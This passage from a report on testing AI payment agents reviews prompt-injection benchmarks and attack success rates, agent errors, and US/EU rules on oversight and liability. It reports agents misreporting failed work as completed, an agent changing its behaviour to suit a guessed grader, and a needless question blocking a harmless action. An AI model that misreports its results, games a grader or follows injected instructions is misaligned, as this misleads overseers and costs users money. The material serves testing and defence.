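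Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payment even without the check, so one objection is that a company could choose one of those instead. Uchibeke replies that all 14 models requested payments in at least a third of the runs that allow a fair comparison, and that the five may have avoided forbidden payments because of which recipients the attacks happened to name. The models' ranking at Level 1, where only their own judgment limited the recipient, did not predict which ones would make forbidden payments at the other levels. The results also come from a contest with a small prize, so they do not show what a determined criminal could do.

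The point about payment requests is weak because most of them were for payments the policy allowed. A better argument uses the rule of three, which gives a model with no failures over the same 790 sessions the same 0.38% upper limit on its failure rate as the check. The test results alone therefore don't show which is more reliable. But a company can inspect the check's code, and that code stays the same when the company changes models, while a model's clean record applies only to the version tested.

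### Why executed payments are better evidence than an AI judge

Uchibeke's main count comes from the record of executed payments. A program compares each recipient with the approved list, without using a model. Two AI judges also read the transcripts, so readers can see what the study would have found if it had relied on them.

One judge, Grok 4.6, found 99.1% of the payments that counted towards the test according to the record. The other, Mistral Medium 3.5, found 64.4% and missed 3,356. These figures cover all five levels, including permitted payments at Level 1, so they do not show how many of the 140 forbidden payments each judge would have caught. Still, a company that used only Mistral Medium 3.5 could have missed about a third of the events it wanted to count.

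The judges also disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.772 overall, 0.521 at Level 5 and 0.167 at Level 3. The Level 3 figure is low partly because payments at that level were so rare that a few disagreements lowered kappa sharply. Safety tests in general have this problem, because the failures they measure should be rare.

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Two AI judges gave the same verdict on about 97% of the criteria they assessed, but Rupawalla points out that two judges can agree and both be wrong.

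An agent's report of its own payments is no substitute for the bank's record. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied agents whose tools failed partway through a task. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed. Testers should use the bank's record to check recipients, amounts and duplicates. They can use AI judges only for matters the record does not contain, such as whether the agent asked its user a clear question, and have people check a sample of the judges' verdicts.

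### Instructions hidden in shops and invoices

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, tests for prompt injection in material that an agent reads while it works. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the payee and the amount from a document that someone else may have written.

AgentDojo's attack texts are fixed, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that rewrites an attack after seeing whether the last version worked. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded after six rounds of changes. Blocking fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can revise and try again.

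Ma and colleagues also measured how ten defences affected ordinary tasks. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better against rewritten attacks. The most effective of these, CaMeL, also did the most harm to ordinary tasks on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by no more than seven percentage points. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE.

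Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With no defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. A test set for payment agents should include vague requests, because people will make them.

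Newer models resist injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is high for a payment agent, because someone who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

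OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a chat-based contest leaves out the attacks that are harder to stop. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in webpages, emails and other material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two rates come from different sets of attacks, so they are only roughly comparable.

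The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent, with no successful attack in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the agent could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2% of the time after 15 attempts.

Testers also need new attacks regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan has held several times since late 2025, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. A company can use such contests to choose a model, but it still has to test its own agent with its own tools and spending check.

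### Testing ordinary purchases

Agents also make payment errors when nobody is attacking them. In one Bank-World task, agents had to credit a customer for returned goods and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. Most of these attempts left the customer $344.20 short. Each payment looked reasonable by itself, so a limit on single payments would not have helped.

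A fixed check in code could have prevented some of the other errors by comparing each payment with its approval and refusing any mismatch. Rupawalla found that, on nine tasks that required approval, 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment had no approval for it or paid a different amount from the one approved.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets of real cryptocurrency to buy data from simulated sellers. On the 54 tasks that mainly tested arithmetic or budgeting, the models succeeded in 580 of 648 runs, or 90%. Across all 80 tasks, five models made no payment or budget errors, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made at least one in 35% of tasks. Making no errors in 80 tasks shows only that a model's error rate is probably below 3.75%. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway the models used.

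To measure wrongful blocking, testers can give the agent purchases that the company would approve and record where each one stops. The agent may never request the payment, the check may refuse it, or the provider may decline it. Improving the policy will help if the check refuses a $40 order because the shop has a new account number, but not if the agent gives up before requesting payment.

### Ambiguous requests, units and currencies

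An agent should ask before it pays when a request has more than one sensible meaning. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Although their instructions told them to ask about ambiguous requests, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 20% to 62%. Choosing between two similar payees is much like choosing between two similar emails, though the tests did not include payment tasks.

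Asking for confirmation can prevent many errors. In a simulation in *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a payment-support assistant had to find the right record among eight. It chose the wrong one 21–26% of the time when it acted on its best guess and 2–4% when it asked for confirmation. But an agent can also ask too often, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a case in which a needless question blocked a harmless action. The test should therefore pair each ambiguous request with a similar one that is clear. For example, "Reorder the toner" is ambiguous if the company has bought two kinds of toner and clear if it has bought only one.

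Unit errors can be much larger. *ReflectPO* (2026) describes a budget of 20,000 renminbi that must be entered in a tool that expects US dollars. The correct entry is $2,857.14, so an agent that enters 20,000 sets the budget at seven times the correct amount. Unit errors on small purchases can stay within a spending limit. For example, if an agent reads a price of 250 cents as $250, the payment still passes a $300 limit. The test should include prices in cents, foreign currencies, prices per box and numbers with a decimal comma.

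A loss in February 2026 shows why testers should also restart the agent partway through a task. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency, sent its entire holding of one token to a stranger on social media, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) values the tokens at nearly half a million dollars and reports two explanations. Outside analysts suspected a decimal error that turned about 52,000 tokens into 52 million, while the agent's owner said that it had lost its memory of the conversation in a crash and misjudged its balance. Tests with awkward numbers might have exposed a decimal error, and restarting the agent during a test might have exposed the memory problem.

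### Duplicate instructions and tool failures

In Chen and colleagues' test, some simulated sellers requested a duplicate payment for data the agent had already bought. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

In one of these tasks, Sonnet spent $0.013 and failed because it paid $0.001 twice for the same file. Opus refused the repeat charge, bought the file from another seller for $0.010, and passed after spending $0.022 in total. A test that measured only spending would have ranked Sonnet's failed run higher. A spending check that identifies duplicates by order number could miss the second charge if the seller gave it a new number, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts for the same item. The test should also include genuine repeat orders, since a company may want a second box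 of the same paper.

Tool failures produce the hardest cases. Li ran 25,930 trials with simulated services, including one for card charges. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in only 0.5% of trials, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the models checked, found nothing and tried again, which led to duplicates in 56% of trials as both requests went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%.

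Most of Li's services did not accept a key for identifying repeat requests. When every service accepted one, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Attaching the key with fixed code is therefore safer than relying on the model to supply it.

The wording of a tool's description can change an agent's decisions. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time. A company should repeat its tests after changing either the model or a tool's description.

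### Setting the pass marks

The table shows a possible test for the office-supplies agent described earlier. The company should test the agent and the spending check together, because it needs to know which payments the whole system makes.

| Test | Example | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | Buy two boxes of paper for under $60 | 300 | No wrong payments; at most 3 purchases blocked or unfinished |
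| Ambiguous requests | "Reorder the toner", after purchases of two kinds | 100, plus 100 clear twins | No payment before asking; at most 5 needless questions |
| Units and currencies | Pay an invoice that gives the price in cents | 300 | No payment of the wrong amount |
| Duplicate instructions | Two employees forward the same invoice | 300, plus 100 genuine repeat orders | No second payment; at most 5 genuine orders blocked |
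| Tool failures | The payment tool times out, and the payment goes through 90 seconds later | 300 | No second payment; no unknown outcome reported as a success |

By the rule of three, 300 trials without an error show an error rate below about 1%, and 100 show a rate below 3%. The acceptable rate depends on the money at stake. A company that makes 100 purchases a month at $80 each would lose at most about $80 a month, on average, if 1% of its payments went to the wrong place. With 10,000 purchases a month, it would lose up to about $8,000, which would justify a much longer test.

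A good agent will sometimes fail a test with a strict pass mark. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 purchases has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 purchases. When an agent fails, staff should find and fix the cause, then run the test again with new tasks, because repeating the old ones until the agent passes would prove very little.

The trials also need to differ, since 300 attempts at the same purchase are not 300 independent trials. Some repetition is still useful because agents are inconsistent. On the 25 Bank-World tasks without follow-up instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only eight tasks.

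Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. During the development of Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon split a $204 credit into two payments because it assumed the grader expected two. The split did no harm, but an agent that acts on guesses about a grader may act differently with real customers. Realistic names, prices and records in the test make such differences less likely.

The whole programme has 1,500 trials. Chen and colleagues' payment tasks cost between 7 cents and $1.97 each, including the cost of running the model, so a similar programme might cost about $100 to $3,000. The programme is cheap enough to repeat whenever the company changes the model, the tools or the policy. After the agent passes, the company can begin a limited release with real money and a low spending cap.

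## What regulators require and who bears the loss

A supervisor or auditor may ask a payment company for proof that its safeguards work. Few rules mention fraud scorers or payment agents by name. US guidance on models covers scorers but leaves out agents, and the EU's AI Act exempts fraud detection from its strictest duties. The strongest obligations come from laws on resilience and unauthorised payments, which apply regardless of the software a company uses. These laws mostly bind banks and licensed payment companies, not shops.

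### US guidance on fraud scorers

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition includes fraud scorers and fallback models, but generally not fixed rules.

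Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it. Validators review the design and compare the model's output with real outcomes, which for a fraud scorer means waiting for chargebacks. The bank then monitors whether changes in products, customers or data have made the model less reliable. If the bank urgently needs to use a model that hasn't been validated, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. That could apply to a fallback model built during an outage.

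The guidance also recommends assessing models together, because a main scorer and its fallback, for example, can fail at once if they share data. A bank that buys its scorer may never see the code, but it should still validate the product and monitor the results.

The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. A bank with no validation report is therefore in a weak position if its scoring model later lets through payments that cause heavy losses.

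### What applies to agents in the US

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. It also excludes fixed code, such as a spending check, so it covers neither the office-supplies agent described earlier nor its main guardrail. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that they had done so.

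In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, and its examples include payments and fraud detection. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

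For AI agents with more autonomy or more serious consequences, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and keep working without it. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), this work can cover fallback processes and outside agents that reach the bank through its customers' channels. The OCC framework creates no requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

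The OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination but don't prescribe specific practices, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a list of questions and documents for their examiners. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks can decide how to monitor, test and challenge their agents but must be able to say how they do it.

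### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. A pay-later company that also used its fraud score to decide who gets credit would probably lose the exception. The list does not include shopping or paying bills, so an ordinary payment agent is not high-risk.

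The high-risk rules are still a useful benchmark, because they describe fail-safe mechanisms unusually directly:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and, where appropriate, halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.
- Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs, a danger similar to that of a stand-in model training on its own decisions.
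- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it and to suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

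Some of the Act's duties apply regardless of risk. Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The original duty was stricter and required them to ensure sufficient knowledge. The transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. One requires developers of a system that talks to people, such as a shopping assistant, to make sure users know it is AI unless that is obvious.

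### Resilience and fraud monitoring

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and most payment companies to test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The act has no exception for fraud detection, so if a bank cannot safely process payments without its fraud scorer, the scorer will probably fall under this duty. The bank must also test its continuity plans every year, including the switch from main systems to backups. The smallest firms have lighter duties.

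Fault injection is a practical way for such a bank to meet a legal requirement. Financial firms that supervisors select must also let testers imitate real attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Firms must report major incidents and have an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions.

DORA sets no minimum accuracy for a fallback model. A bank could pass its yearly test with a fallback that answers on time but catches little fraud. EU rules on customer authentication partly fill this gap. They require payment providers to monitor transactions for fraud, and normally to confirm the payer's identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A provider may skip that step for an online payment that a real-time risk analysis finds to be low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. For card payments, the limits are:

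| Largest payment that can skip the identity check | Highest permitted fraud rate, by value |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

If the scorer is down and no fallback can do the risk analysis, the provider cannot use this exemption. Unless another one applies, it has to ask for proof of identity, even for a €20 payment that the approve-or-decline rule would let through.

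Fraud during an outage can also put the exemption at risk later. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter and loses €100,000 to fraud, a rate of 0.10%. Another €50,000 of fraud during an outage would raise the rate to 0.15%. The provider would have to report the higher rate to its supervisor, and would lose the exemption if the rate stayed above the limit for two quarters in a row.

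In August 2025, a committee set up by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, addressed AI fallbacks more directly. It recommended that financial firms extend their continuity plans to cover deteriorating AI models as well as system failures, and that they set up fallbacks and rehearse them regularly. These plans would cover a scoring model that responds promptly but produces wrong scores, a problem that a plan written for outages may miss. The recommendation is not binding in itself.

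### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

If a user tells an AI agent to spend no more than $200 on concert tickets and it spends $380, who bears the loss in the US depends partly on the type of payment.

Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised debit card payments and bank account transfers to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or other access device within two business days of discovering it is missing. The limit rises to $500 after that, and customers can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it. But a payment is not "unauthorised" if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, a customer is fully liable for payments by a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that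 person's payments.

If the same reasoning applies to agents, the user bears the extra $180, and switching off the agent in its own app may not be enough, because the rule depends on notice to the bank. But the rule refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, and it is unclear whether the company behind an agent would count as the person making the payment.

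Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's loss to $50 if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An AI agent that the customer connected to the card may well have apparent authority, in which case the limit would not apply. But customers can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, so a customer who refuses a wrong delivery may have a case.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. If the customer and the bank agreed that an AI agent's signed request counts as consent, the bank can argue that even a mistaken purchase was authorised. Without such an agreement, the bank has a weaker case. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. A customer who was grossly negligent,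 perhaps by giving an agent a banking password, can lose the right to a refund. But if the bank did not require two-factor authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

| What happened | US debit card or transfer | US credit card | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen payment details | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly | Mostly the issuer | Mostly the payment provider |
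| An agent the user connected exceeds its instructions | Probably the user, until they notify the bank | Probably the user, if the agent had apparent authority | Depends on the agreed form of consent |
| A prompt injection takes over the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the provider has a weak case if it required no two-factor authentication |
| The agent follows its instructions but chooses badly | User | User, unless they can refuse or return the goods | User, unless they can return the goods |

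Companies have less protection than consumers, and Regulation E does not cover business accounts. Under US commercial law, a company is usually bound by a transfer that its bank accepted in good faith after following an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. PSD2 lets payment providers and business customers agree to drop several of its protections.

### How liability affects guardrails

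A company has a direct financial reason to build a guardrail only if it bears enough of the losses that the guardrail prevents. Let s be the company's share of each loss, d the reduction in the error rate, L the average loss and k the cost of the guardrail per purchase. The guardrail pays for itself when

sdL > k.

Suppose a better spending check costs an agent's provider 10 cents per purchase and cuts the share of $100 purchases made in error from 1% to 0.2%. The check prevents an average of 80 cents in losses per purchase, which is more than it costs. But the provider saves money only if it bears more than 12.5% of the losses. If the user bears them all, the provider's main incentive to add the check is to keep its customers.

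If the provider bore the whole loss, users would have less reason to write clear instructions or read confirmation screens. Leaving users with a small fixed share, like the $50 in the card rules, would preserve some of that incentive. If banks bore the loss instead, they could decline agents' payments or ask for proof of identity more often, since they cannot fix the agent.

Contracts can weaken the incentive further. According to the American Banker article, AI suppliers cap their liability at 12 months of fees in their contracts. A company that pays $200 a month for its agent could recover at most $2,400 of the $9,900 lost to an unnoticed error in the earlier example.

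### The dispute between banks and agent providers

The banks' best argument is that the AI provider has the user's instructions and the banks do not. The provider also chooses the model and can test it before release. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

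Providers can reply that the mistake is not always theirs. Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the user may have been vague, or the shop's own agent may have negotiated worse terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Its terms make the shop responsible for delivery and returns, and preserve the user's rights to dispute card payments. A provider has a good defence if the user saw and approved the exact purchase, but a much weaker one if the agent acted alone.

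Wagman wants the industry to settle liability in advance, for example by assigning each loss to the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card networks set a precedent with chip cards by making whichever side had not adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud. A similar rule might assign the loss to a provider that did not obtain a mandate, or to a shop or bank that did not check one. It would not resolve cases where everyone checked a valid mandate and the agent still misjudged what the user wanted. The banks' argument is strongest in those cases because the error arises in the provider's software.

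Some card issuers may accept the loss voluntarily. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against agents' incorrect purchases. For other users, the article relayed a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss regardless of who is legally liable.

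### Evidence an auditor could ask for

The duties below bind banks and licensed payment companies, with exceptions for some small firms. An item marked as good practice may still appear in supervisors' guidance.

| Evidence | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| List of fraud models and agents, with an owner and permitted uses for each | Good practice | Duty to keep an inventory of computer systems (DORA); the other details are good practice |
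| Validation report comparing the scorer's results with confirmed fraud | Good practice (SR 26-2) | Good practice |
| Alarm thresholds and records of how staff responded | Good practice (SR 26-2) | Duty to detect anomalies (DORA); thresholds for model drift are good practice |
| Written response to each type of AI failure, with a cap on unscored payments | Good practice | Duty to have continuity plans (DORA); the cap is good practice |
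| Results of the latest switch to the fallback and back | Good practice | Yearly duty for critical systems (DORA) |
| Quarterly fraud rates | Good practice | Duty, if the provider skips identity checks for low-risk payments |
| Agent's spending policy, and a log of allowed and refused requests | Good practice | Good practice |
| Proof that the customer authorised a disputed payment | Duty for consumer transfers; a signed mandate is good practice | Duty (PSD2); a signed mandate is good practice |
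| Dates of complaints, investigations and refunds | Duty for consumer payments (Regulations E and Z) | Duty (PSD2) |
| Record of a kill-switch drill, including who may use the switch | Good practice | Good practice; high-risk AI needs a means of human intervention from 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier's test results and an exit plan | Good practice | Exit plan is a duty for critical functions (DORA); test results are good practice |
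| Incident log and reports to the supervisor | Duty to report serious computer incidents; a full log is good practice | Duty (DORA) |
| Staff training on AI | Good practice | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act); the form is up to the company |
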